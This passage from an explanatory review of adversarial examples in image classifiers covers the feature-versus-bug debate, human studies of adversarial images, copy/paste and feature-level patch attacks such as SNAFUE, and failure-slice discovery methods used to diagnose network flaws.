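| Attacks that also fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the examples: share of clean pictures given the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: share of clean pictures given the next label in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's examples recognised the visible objects and gave them the wrong names, as a person would have expected from the mislabelled pictures. His perturbations had made the attacked network predict the target class, but the new network learned nothing about that class from them.

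Nakkiran also built a task in which networks become vulnerable without any non-robust features in the data. The pictures were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could classify them correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

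In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be bugs. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs would not remove them all. They also thought Nakkiran's examples supported their account, because the examples did not fool new networks and new networks learned nothing from them.

Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the real data. For example, one could add a useless but fragile term to a measure of furriness. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition permits such constructions, but point out that an attack on this feature would reverse only the useless term. A network trained on the relabelled pictures would then associate furriness with the wrong label and do badly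 on clean pictures, which isn't what happened.

Later work has refined the distinction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter standard: if non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. The paper argues that they don't meet this standard. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without directly using non-robust features.

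The distinction affects which repairs could work. Retraining from a different random start would probably remove a blind spot like Nakkiran's, though the new network may have others. It probably wouldn't remove a vulnerability that comes from a pattern in the data. A developer can't tell which kind of flaw a network has by looking at the noise. Testing the example on several separately trained networks gives some indication, since Nakkiran's examples almost never fooled a new network and the standard ones often did. But the developer still wouldn't know what the pattern is.

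### What people can read in adversarial images

Much of this debate assumes that people can't make sense of the patterns that networks respond to. Zhou and Firestone tested this assumption in eight online experiments with 1,800 participants. They told participants that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels, and asked them to guess those labels. In one experiment, they instead asked participants how they would label the pictures themselves.

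The pictures came from five published sets. Some were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. Others were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in a corner, and computer-generated objects with adversarial textures. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers later calculated participants' average agreement with the network from the same data (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020).

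| Pictures and choice of answers | Participants analysed | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
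| "Television static": match a label to one of 8 images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: choose among the 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise in a corner: network's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects: network's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures. Dujmović and colleagues objected that counting how many participants scored above chance exaggerates the agreement. In the two experiments with 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of participants who chose labels at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 people in those experiments matched the network on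 even half of the pictures.

Most of the remaining agreement came from a minority of the pictures. One fooling image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like one. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels, and ran five experiments to test this.

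In one of them, 200 participants labelled ten fooling images, each of which a network had classified with more than 99% confidence. They chose from four labels each time, so chance agreement with the network was 25%. Participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen to share a visible feature with the picture. The two groups' agreement rates differed by 1.52 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. For example, the network labelled a picture containing a bright orange curve "volcano". People could tell that it probably wasn't a penguin, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp also fitted the curve.

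Agreement also depended heavily on which image the researchers used for a class. For each of ten classes, they asked a separate group which of five fooling images looked most like the class and which looked least like it. A hundred participants who saw the most similar images agreed with the network well above chance (d = 2.01). Another hundred who saw the least similar images agreed with it less often than chance (d = 0.99), although the network was equally confident about both sets. So a person may see why the network labels one adversarial image "penguin" but not why it gives another the same label.

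In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues generated new television-static images with a standard attack and asked participants to pick the one out of three that matched a label. Participants did no better than chance on any of the images.

Zhou and Firestone suggested that people will usually see a resemblance to the target class if the noise is visible, the attack works across different networks and the attacked network is about as accurate as people. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 images that each fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Participants did much better than chance when the wrong labels were random (d = 1.87) but slightly worse than chance when they were carefully chosen (d = 0.31). The images apparently had something in common with their target classes, but not enough for people to identify the class.

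The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* is more cautious about what the agreement implies about how similar people and machines are. For diagnosis, the experiments' main limitation is that the changes to the pictures were visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda photograph, even with only two labels to choose from. They thought this might reflect the limits of human eyesight more than how people recognise objects.

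A developer's task also differs from the one in these experiments. The developer already knows that the network answered "volcano" and needs to find out which property of the picture caused that answer. Neither study measured how well people do that. The orange curve is a plausible guess, but the developer would have to test it by running the network on other pictures with orange curves.

### Small effects of faint perturbations

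People seem to pick up something from perturbations that look like meaningless noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first showed 38 people pictures very briefly, for instance of a dog, and asked them to choose between the true class and the class the attack aimed for. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size but removes most of its effect on networks. Participants made about 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the unflipped perturbation (d = 0.66). However, the changes were fairly large, at up to 32 brightness steps, and may have covered up useful details.

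Later experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and let participants look for as long as they liked. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices leaned slightly towards the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about. A preference for the cleaner or the more distorted picture cannot explain this, because it would have produced the same answer to both questions. Two related experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, gave similar results.

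The effect on people was small. With changes of at most 2 steps, participants in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time (d = 0.18), while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. A researcher would need about 4,900 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 52% over 50%. Researchers could collect that many online, but a developer looking at one pair of pictures would not notice the effect.

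These results weaken the claim that non-robust features mean nothing to people. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. But a slight bias in the choices of several hundred people doesn't explain what is wrong with a network, and the participants didn't have to say what made one picture more like a cat.

The attacked network also affects how visible the structure is. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network that uses self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. When 396 participants were asked which of two perturbed pictures looked more like the target class, they tended to choose the one from the self-attention network (d = 0.91). That network's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

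### More readable perturbations from robust networks

Tsipras and others, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, observed that the gradients of networks trained on adversarial examples look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. A perturbation that follows these gradients tends to change visible parts of the object instead of adding noise.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the pictures in two classes follow bell curves with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the pictures vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier computes a weighted sum with weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the directions vary independently, each weight is proportional to the difference between the classes in that direction divided by the variance. The gradient points along these weights, so a direction in which the classes hardly differ can dominate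 it if the pictures vary even less in that direction.

In a picture with just two measurements, the first might have a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a variance of 1, while the second has a mean of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They separate the classes equally well, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But their weights are 1 and 10, so an attacker gets ten times as much effect from changing the second measurement by the same amount, although the visible difference between the classes is almost entirely in the first. The gradient is about 79 degrees from the line joining the two class averages.

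Robust training changes the covariance that the classifier learns to

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the permitted attack becomes larger. The formula increases small variances by a much greater factor than large ones. With λ = 4, the two variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.33. The gradient is now only about 20 degrees from the line between the class averages. To push this classifier towards the other class, an attacker has to make the picture look more like a typical member of that class. Photographs and deep networks are far more complicated, but the model shows how removing the reward for fragile features can make perturbations easier to read.

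Unfortunately, this doesn't help a developer who needs to diagnose an ordinary network. Robust training produces a different network, and its readable perturbations show what the robust network relies on. Robust training discourages the use of non-robust features, so these perturbations probably won't show any that the ordinary network uses. The developer could replace the ordinary network with the robust one, but the robust one is usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. In the model with two bell curves, the robust classifier loses some accuracy because it makes less use of a measurement that does separate the classes. This loss isn't inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

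A robust network can also have flaws. A grassy background survives small changes to every pixel, so it can be a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. A cow detector could therefore resist every permitted perturbation and still fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Adversarial perturbations of its images might show grass, which would be a useful clue, but the developer would still have to check that the grass changed the answer. If the network will not be retrained, the developer has to make the attack readable instead, for example by limiting it to features that people can name.

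## Can an attack be built from features that a person can name?

In the earliest attacks of this kind, researchers studied the inside of a network, guessed which object would mislead it, and pasted a photograph of that object into another picture instead of searching for a perturbation. This is called a copy/paste attack if the network misclassifies the resulting picture.

### A baseball, an igloo and a military vehicle

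Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2014. At one random spot in each photograph, they recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes in its inner layers. They placed similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map, divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. They then generated a picture for each cell that would produce roughly those average activations. The resulting map, called an activation atlas, has regions such as fur, water, fruit and lettering, each labelled with the category it most supports.

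The researchers used an atlas to compare "grey whale" with "great white shark". One picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same activations for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

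They also tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the network's answer to the target class in about two photographs out of five, or about half if the researchers chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a square of random noise, to check that it wasn't working only by covering part of the original object. But they tested only one network, and the method did not yield an object to paste for every pair of classes. They noted that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably.

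In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined individual neurons, the units that each compute one of a layer's activations, in a network that recognised scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each neuron in the last layer before the output, they marked the parts of many pictures where it responded most strongly. A program then looked for a logical phrase, such as "water or river, but not blue", that described the same parts. It scored each phrase by the area that the phrase and the neuron both covered, divided by the total area that either covered.

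One neuron that raised the score for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked quite reliably unless the igloo was too small. It didn't work on other networks trained on the same scenes, so the flaw was probably specific to that network. The phrases describing neurons were also rough. Even when a phrase could combine up to ten concepts, the average score was 0.099, which means that a phrase and its neuron shared about a tenth of the area they covered between them.

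Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the logical phrases with ordinary English. Their program, MILAN, collects the 15 image regions that activate a neuron most strongly, E, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d).

The first term favours descriptions that a person would give of those regions, and the second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron. MILAN's description of one neuron mentioned both animals and vehicles. The researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network classified the result as "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" category contains amphibious vehicles, not frogs or newts, so this was a reasonable description of the pasted object. The researchers considered it completely unrelated to the vehicle,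 which shows that judging a copy/paste attack requires knowing what the labels mean.

With either neuron method, a developer also has to start from a neuron and accept whatever mistake it leads to. The developer can't start from a question such as "what would make this network mistake a bee for a fly?"

### Searching inside an image generator

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, by Casper and colleagues, addresses this question with a method similar to the search for the toaster sticker. The program adjusts the latent activations of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of adjusting the patch's pixels directly.

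BigGAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a category into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. Each latent activation in the generator affects many pixels, and the later layers have learned to turn activations into the shapes and textures of ImageNet photographs. Changing these activations therefore tends to produce recognisable objects and patterns, whereas changing pixels one by one tends to produce noise. Casper and colleagues call the results feature-level attacks and compare them to the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which are easy to describe and startle many different predators in many settings.

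The search looks for the change δ to the generator's activations that solves

minimise E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l))].

A produces the patch, applies a transformation t and pastes the patch into source image x at location l. C is the network under attack. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of C's confidence in the target class. The loss is about 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. E is the average over source images, locations and transformations, which include blur, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective.

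The regularisation term R penalises patches with unwanted properties. In the basic attack, it contains only the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising this variation discourages fine speckle.

The researchers also tried two other ways of adding a feature. In a "region" attack, the search replaces a block of the generator's activations while it produces a whole scene, so the feature becomes part of the scene. For a "generalized patch", they cut out the 10% of pixels that a region attack changed most and pasted that irregular shape into other pictures. Square patches were generally the most successful.

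### Disguising the patch

The simplest way to make a network answer "fly" is to draw a fly. That would reveal little about the network, since "fly" is a fair answer when the picture contains one. Casper and colleagues therefore added three terms that push the patch to look like something else:

R(a) = λ₁ TV(a) + λ₂ L_D(P(a)) + λ₃ H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄ L(C′(P(a)), target).

Here, a is the picture with the patch in it, P cuts the patch out and enlarges it to a full picture, and C′ is a second classifier. The λs set the weight of each term.

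| Term | What makes it small |
|---|---|
| TV, total variation | Neighbouring pixels are similar |
| L_D, the discriminator's loss | BigGAN's discriminator accepts the patch as a real photograph |
| H, entropy | C′ is confident that the patch shows one particular category |
| −L, minus the cross-entropy | C′ has little confidence that the patch shows the target class |

Entropy is zero when C′ assigns all its confidence to one category and about 6.9 when it assigns equal confidence to 1,000 categories. The search could lower the entropy by producing a perfect fly, but the last term penalizes that. The researchers don't choose the disguise in advance. For C′, they used networks trained on adversarial examples, because these gave patches that were easier to interpret. This fits the earlier finding that such networks have more readable gradients.

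The disguise is meant to help a person learn which realistic features cause mistakes, but it doesn't always succeed. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane (the bird) when enlarged, but its colours and patterning also resembled a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suspect that the crane's details fade when the patch shrinks to the size used in the attack, leaving mostly the pufferfish-like pattern. The disguise terms cannot penalise this because C′ receives only the enlarged version.

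### How well the patches worked

The main target was a ResNet-50, and each patch was a square covering one-sixteenth of the image. Casper and colleagues compared seven attacks, including the full method, several versions with one or more parts removed, and the pixel-level method of Brown and colleagues. For each attack, they made patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the ResNet-50 did not label as the target when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class.

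The pixel-level patches were the least effective of the seven versions. All seven used the same transformations, total-variation penalty and kind of starting image, so the comparison is fairly even. However, it excludes every patch that the network recognised as the target, which may have removed some of the strongest pixel-level patches.

It is less certain whether the patches are easier for people to read. The researchers judged the fully disguised ones best by eye, but they did not have a group of other people rate the patches. They also measured how confidently another network, Inception-v3, recognised the disguise, as a stand-in for how realistic a person would find it. The full method did well on this measure, but so did the version without the discriminator term, so that term may add little.

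To test whether the attack works in the physical world, the researchers made another 100 disguised patches and printed the ten that had worked best digitally. They photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Over the 90 photographs, the network's average confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the average for the same patches in the digital test. The results varied a lot between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.318.

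The printed patches' average of 0.312 is about 130 times the 0.0024 that ordinary pasted images of the target classes achieved in the digital test. This ratio overstates the patches' advantage because it compares the ten best of 100 patches with an average over unselected images, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A patch that still works after printing, and next to an object that was not used in the search, must depend on something more robust than an exact set of pixel values.

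Some patches show which features the network associates with a class, without further experiments. Patches aimed at "barbershop" contained the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible cue, while those aimed at "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, which Casper and colleagues describe as a socially harmful bias. They acknowledge that simpler visualisation methods could also find such associations between a feature and a single class.

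### A traffic light next to a bee

For the bee, Casper and colleagues used the basic attack without the disguise terms, with bee photographs as the source images and "fly" as the target. The search produced the patch with coloured circles mentioned earlier.

Searching on pictures of bees helps to find features such as coloured circles, which don't suggest a fly but can still make a classifier favour "fly" over "bee". The classifier turns its scores into confidences so that the odds of "fly" against "bee" equal e raised to the difference between the two scores. If a pair of wings adds 5 to both scores, the odds stay the same. If coloured circles leave the "fly" score unchanged but lower the "bee" score by 5, the odds of "fly" rise by a factor of about 148. A picture optimised only to look as fly-like as possible would show the wings, because they raise the "fly" score, while a search that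 starts from bees would find the circles, because they lower the "bee" score.

The researchers checked this with a method inspired by the activation atlas. They generated images that strongly activated the network's outputs for "fly" and "bee", and saw little in the fly images that resembled a traffic light. In a second case, the attack suggested that a blue object would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the images generated for African elephants were no bluer than those for Indian elephants. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers judged the images themselves and the comparison method was their own adaptation.

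The circles led them to hypothesise that adding colourful balls to a picture of a bee makes the network label it "fly". They took a photograph of a traffic light, a common object with coloured discs, and pasted it into a picture that the network had labelled "bee" with 55% confidence. The network then labelled the picture "fly" with 97% confidence.

### Why pasting tests the interpretation

The photograph of the traffic light also had an effect, although it contains none of the pixels that the search produced. The patch therefore probably did not work through something that the researchers overlooked, such as a faint texture between the coloured circles.

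The copy/paste step therefore turns a description into a testable prediction. The person must say in advance which natural object will cause which wrong answer, and the network's output shows whether they were right. A correct prediction also gives the developer a description of the flaw in terms of ordinary objects, which the original patch doesn't provide.

But one success doesn't confirm every part of the description. A traffic light has a dark casing and a tall, narrow shape as well as coloured discs, and any of these might have changed the answer. Pasting in coloured balls, and then a traffic light with its lamps covered, would help show which features mattered.

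Casper and colleagues also tried up to ten natural patches for most pairs of classes, which made it more likely that one would work by luck. If an irrelevant object had a 10% chance of working, at least one of ten would work about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The true chance is probably much lower than 10%, but for similar classes, such as bees and flies, it is likely to be higher than the 0.0024 baseline for random classes. The paper shows the six source images, out of 50, on which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. These pictures establish that the failure exists, but not how common it is among bee photographs. Carter and colleagues had a weaker method for finding objects to paste, but their test on 1,000 photographs gives a better idea of how often a pasted object works.

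A traffic light floating beside a bee is also an unlikely photograph, because the two objects don't naturally appear together that way and the pasted edges are visible. The result is still more relevant to deployment than a list of pixel changes, since real objects can occur together in ways that nobody anticipated. It is most directly relevant where people edit pictures on purpose. For example, Casper and colleagues mention that people have evaded pornography filters by inserting other images into the pictures.

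### The cost in human effort

A person has to look at each set of patches, think of a natural object that resembles them, find photographs of it and test them. The person's expectations can affect every stage. Someone who doesn't think of traffic lights may conclude that the coloured circles mean nothing, and someone with a favourite theory may keep trying objects until one works.

This process has produced few attacks. In 2023, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* reported nine known copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks, three each from Carter, Hernandez and Casper and their colleagues. Hernandez and colleagues designed each of theirs for a single photograph. Casper and colleagues also presented a fourth attack, meant to make the network mistake traffic lights for flies, but a later paper of theirs reports that those examples failed. Copy/paste attacks have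 been much easier to make between related classes. Mistaking an Indian elephant for an African one is rarely dangerous, so we can learn little from the known successes about the confusions that would worry a safety engineer most.

Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. They report that the search becomes slower and less successful as they add requirements for the patch, such as working on any image, surviving transformations and being disguised. They then also have to screen more of the results by hand.

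The search is also limited to features that the generator can draw. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, so it would be a poor tool for finding the metal markers that misled the X-ray networks. A developer of medical software would need a generator trained on X-rays, and even that might not reproduce a small marker in the corner of an image well enough for the search to exploit it. Better generators would help, but a person would still have to interpret the patches, a step that the later paper's method was designed to automate.

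## Can natural images that fool a network be found automatically?

In the attacks described so far, a person had to guess which real object would have the same effect as a synthetic patch. In their 2022 paper on automated copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues replaced this guess with a search method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). It searches a large collection of ordinary pictures for those that produce activations similar to the synthetic patches' activations. A person only has to interpret the pictures it returns.

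### The search, step by step

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. For each pair of source and target classes, the program does the following:

1. It makes 30 synthetic patches with a version of the feature-level attack and keeps the 10 most effective.
2. It runs these patches and a pool of natural pictures through the network, and records the activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. This turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, called its embedding.
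3. It measures how similar each natural picture's embedding is to that of each synthetic patch.
4. It drops any natural picture for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest classes. From the rest, it takes the 300 most similar to any synthetic patch.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random places in 50 photographs of the source class, and keeps the 10 that most increase the network's confidence in the target.

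The paper reports a pool of 265,457 pictures, but the sources it lists (ImageNet's validation set, three other image collections and four trojan triggers) add up to 245,457. The pictures don't need labels.

The measure of similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers are proportional. No activation in this layer is negative, so the similarity is 0 only when the two pictures activate entirely different features. The network's score for each class is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers, plus a constant, so two pictures with the same embedding would get the same scores. The layer also averages over all positions in a picture, so a patch that covers only part of a scene, here about 15%, should produce weaker activations than the same patch does on its own.

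Before the comparison, the program reduces the weight of activations that vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches, because an activation that all the patches share is more likely to be part of the reason they work. Each activation's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that would be negative. The paper also describes multiplying each synthetic patch's embedding by a measure of the patch's success. Taken literally, this would only remove the weakest patch, whose multiplier is zero, because multiplying an embedding by a positive number doesn't change the cosine.

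Trying every picture in the pool on 50 photographs would take more than 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, compared with 15,000 for the shortlist of 300. The program can also reuse the pool's embeddings for every pair. Making the synthetic patches takes most of the remaining time, but Casper and colleagues found that 4 patches worked about as well as 64. Using fewer makes the search faster, but the finding also suggests that the patches are largely redundant. If they all exploit the same weakness, the search may miss others.

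### How often the patches worked

Casper and colleagues first tested SNAFUE on the nine known copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks. It found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases, some of the patches had features similar to those people had found by hand, and SNAFUE also found new features.

They then looked for new flaws. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected patches. They defined a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate for 963 of the 5,000 pairs, which is 19.3%, though the paper prints 19.5%.

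As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached the 50% mark, and SNAFUE's patches reached it about two-thirds as often. The control is useful mainly for showing that 50% is a demanding standard, since even a real piece of the target usually fails to change the network's answer in half the photographs. Its higher success rate doesn't make it a better way to study the network, because pasting in a piece of the target reveals no more than drawing a fly to get the answer "fly".

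The control doesn't show whether comparing embeddings helped. To test that, the researchers would have needed to screen 300 pictures drawn at random from the same filtered pool and count how many of the best ten reached 50%. The success rates are also probably a little too high, because the program chose and scored the patches using the same 50 photographs of each class.

For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch worked on at least one photograph. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because each pair had 500 combinations of patch and photograph, and the network already tended to confuse the two classes.

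Unrelated classes were much harder. Casper and colleagues used ten kinds of clothing as source classes and ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets, with failures to detect pedestrians in mind. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches reached the 50% mark, although the synthetic patches usually did. For 87 of the 100 pairs, some natural patch worked on at least one photograph. The network could evidently mistake clothing for traffic objects. The natural patches may have done poorly because the pool contained no picture with the right features, because the search missed it, or because natural objects rarely have such an effect. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

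### Flaws from the data and flaws from the representation

Some of the successful patches suggest biases in the training data. Pasting in a cat made the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and pasting in a young child made it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Cats often sit in cardboard boxes and children ride tricycles, so photographs of cartons and tricycles probably contain cats and children more often than photographs of envelopes and tandems do. Training on such photographs would reward a network for using the cat or child as a shortcut to the label.

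Casper and colleagues think other errors come from the features that the network happened to learn. Black and white birds made it output "killer whale", parallel lines "spatula", and red or orange cars "fiddler crab". Since photographs of fiddler crabs presumably don't contain many cars, a more likely explanation is that the network represents two different things with nearly the same activations because they share a colour or pattern.

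The distinction matters for repairs because, as with Nakkiran's blind spots, retraining is more likely to remove a flaw in one network's representation than a flaw that comes from the data. But Casper and colleagues assigned the examples to these groups by judgement. They could have tested the data explanation by counting cats in the training photographs of cartons, and the representation explanation by trying the patches on a second ResNet18. The causes may also overlap, since black and white markings help identify killer whales in the training data.

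### Coherent pictures with an unclear meaning

Casper and colleagues describe several ways in which SNAFUE can fail. The pool may not contain the harmful feature, or the search may overlook it. The patches may resemble the target class and still get through the filter. For example, when the researchers tried to make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, the search returned photographs of African elephants. The patches may also have nothing visible in common, as happened when the researchers tried to make the network mistake damselflies for dragonflies.

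The fifth problem, ambiguity, is the most serious for diagnosis because the result can look like a success. One search looked for patches that would make the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla, both reddish-brown dogs. Several of the resulting pictures showed brown animals, several showed eyes or noses, and several had blue backgrounds or green grass. Any of these features could have caused the error. A developer who decides that the grass caused it may collect hundreds of photographs of dogs on lawns and find nothing wrong, or add them to the training set and leave the flaw in place.

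The developer needs pictures that show some of the features without the others, such as brown fur with no face in view. More patches from the same search may not provide them, because the features tend to occur together. Testing every combination of five features would take 32 kinds of picture.

The researchers also tried to automate the description. BLIP, a captioning model, described each of the ten patches in a set, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. In this small trial, the method worked for the cats and the children, where the flaws came from objects appearing together. It mostly failed where the flaws came from a shared colour or pattern. The summaries for the birds and the cars mostly named the objects but missed key qualities such as colour, and ChatGPT reported no common theme for the parallel lines. Newer captioning models would probably do better, but captions still tend to name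 objects first.

### Grouping the mistakes in an existing dataset

SNAFUE can put a cat beside an envelope even if no photograph shows both. Other methods start from mistakes the network has already made on labelled pictures, and look for what those pictures have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect a collapsed lung partly by recognising the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Such networks often miss the condition in patients without a drain, who could die if they are not diagnosed. If the records don't show who has a drain, the developer has to find this group, called a slice, from the images.

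Domino uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It then sorts the pictures into groups j by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ,

where zᵢ is a picture's embedding, yᵢ its correct label and ŷᵢ the network's answer. If γ is zero, each group contains pictures that look alike. A larger γ favours groups in which the network also makes the same kind of mistake. To name a group, the program takes its average embedding, subtracts the average for the class and chooses the closest phrase from a prepared list.

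Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the slice in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. When the slice came from a misleading cue, though, sorting the pictures by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's grouping.

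*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method. For each class, it takes CLIP embeddings of labelled pictures that were not used in training and finds the flat boundary that best separates the pictures the network got right from those it got wrong. The direction at right angles to this boundary runs from easy pictures to hard ones, and a caption whose embedding points the same way describes the flaw. For one network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the hard cat pictures showed white cats on grass. On ImageNet, the method showed that a network's success in recognising a tench, a kind of fish, depended on whether a person was holding it.

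The method also found a plausible shortcut in chest X-rays. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% of the X-rays were taken from front to back, but these made up 55% of the network's errors. Hospitals use this view when a patient is too ill to stand, so the network may have treated it as a sign of disease. However, the method finds only one direction per class, so if a class has two unrelated flaws, it will find the more prominent one or a mixture of both.

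Both methods need a labelled dataset, an embedding that captures the relevant feature and a list of candidate descriptions. They can't find a failure that is absent from the dataset or appears in it only once, because a single example can't form a group. They would therefore miss a sticker that appears in one picture in a million, as would the test set. They may also miss a feature that CLIP represents poorly, or find it but mislabel it. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

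Later methods relax some of these limits but need other inputs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) distinguishes groups where a network misidentifies a concept from groups where it recognises every concept but the combination is rare. It needs pictures fully annotated with the relevant concepts. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the approach from whole pictures to individual objects in a scene. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether particular errors belong to a group.

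### Generating new mistakes and correcting them

Defuse, which found the confusion between 50 and 80 km/h signs, looks for errors on pictures it generates, so it doesn't depend on mistakes already in the dataset. Slack and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They used 15 numbers for traffic signs and 10 for handwritten digits and house numbers. Defuse makes small random changes to these numbers to produce altered pictures, such as a thinner 6, and groups the ones the classifier gets wrong, without fixing the number of groups in advance.

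People then check ten pictures from each group. If the classifier is wrong on more than half, they give the whole group one correct label, which saves labelling each picture separately. The researchers trained the classifier further on these groups and the original data.

| Pictures | Groups of errors | Accuracy on those groups, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
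| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
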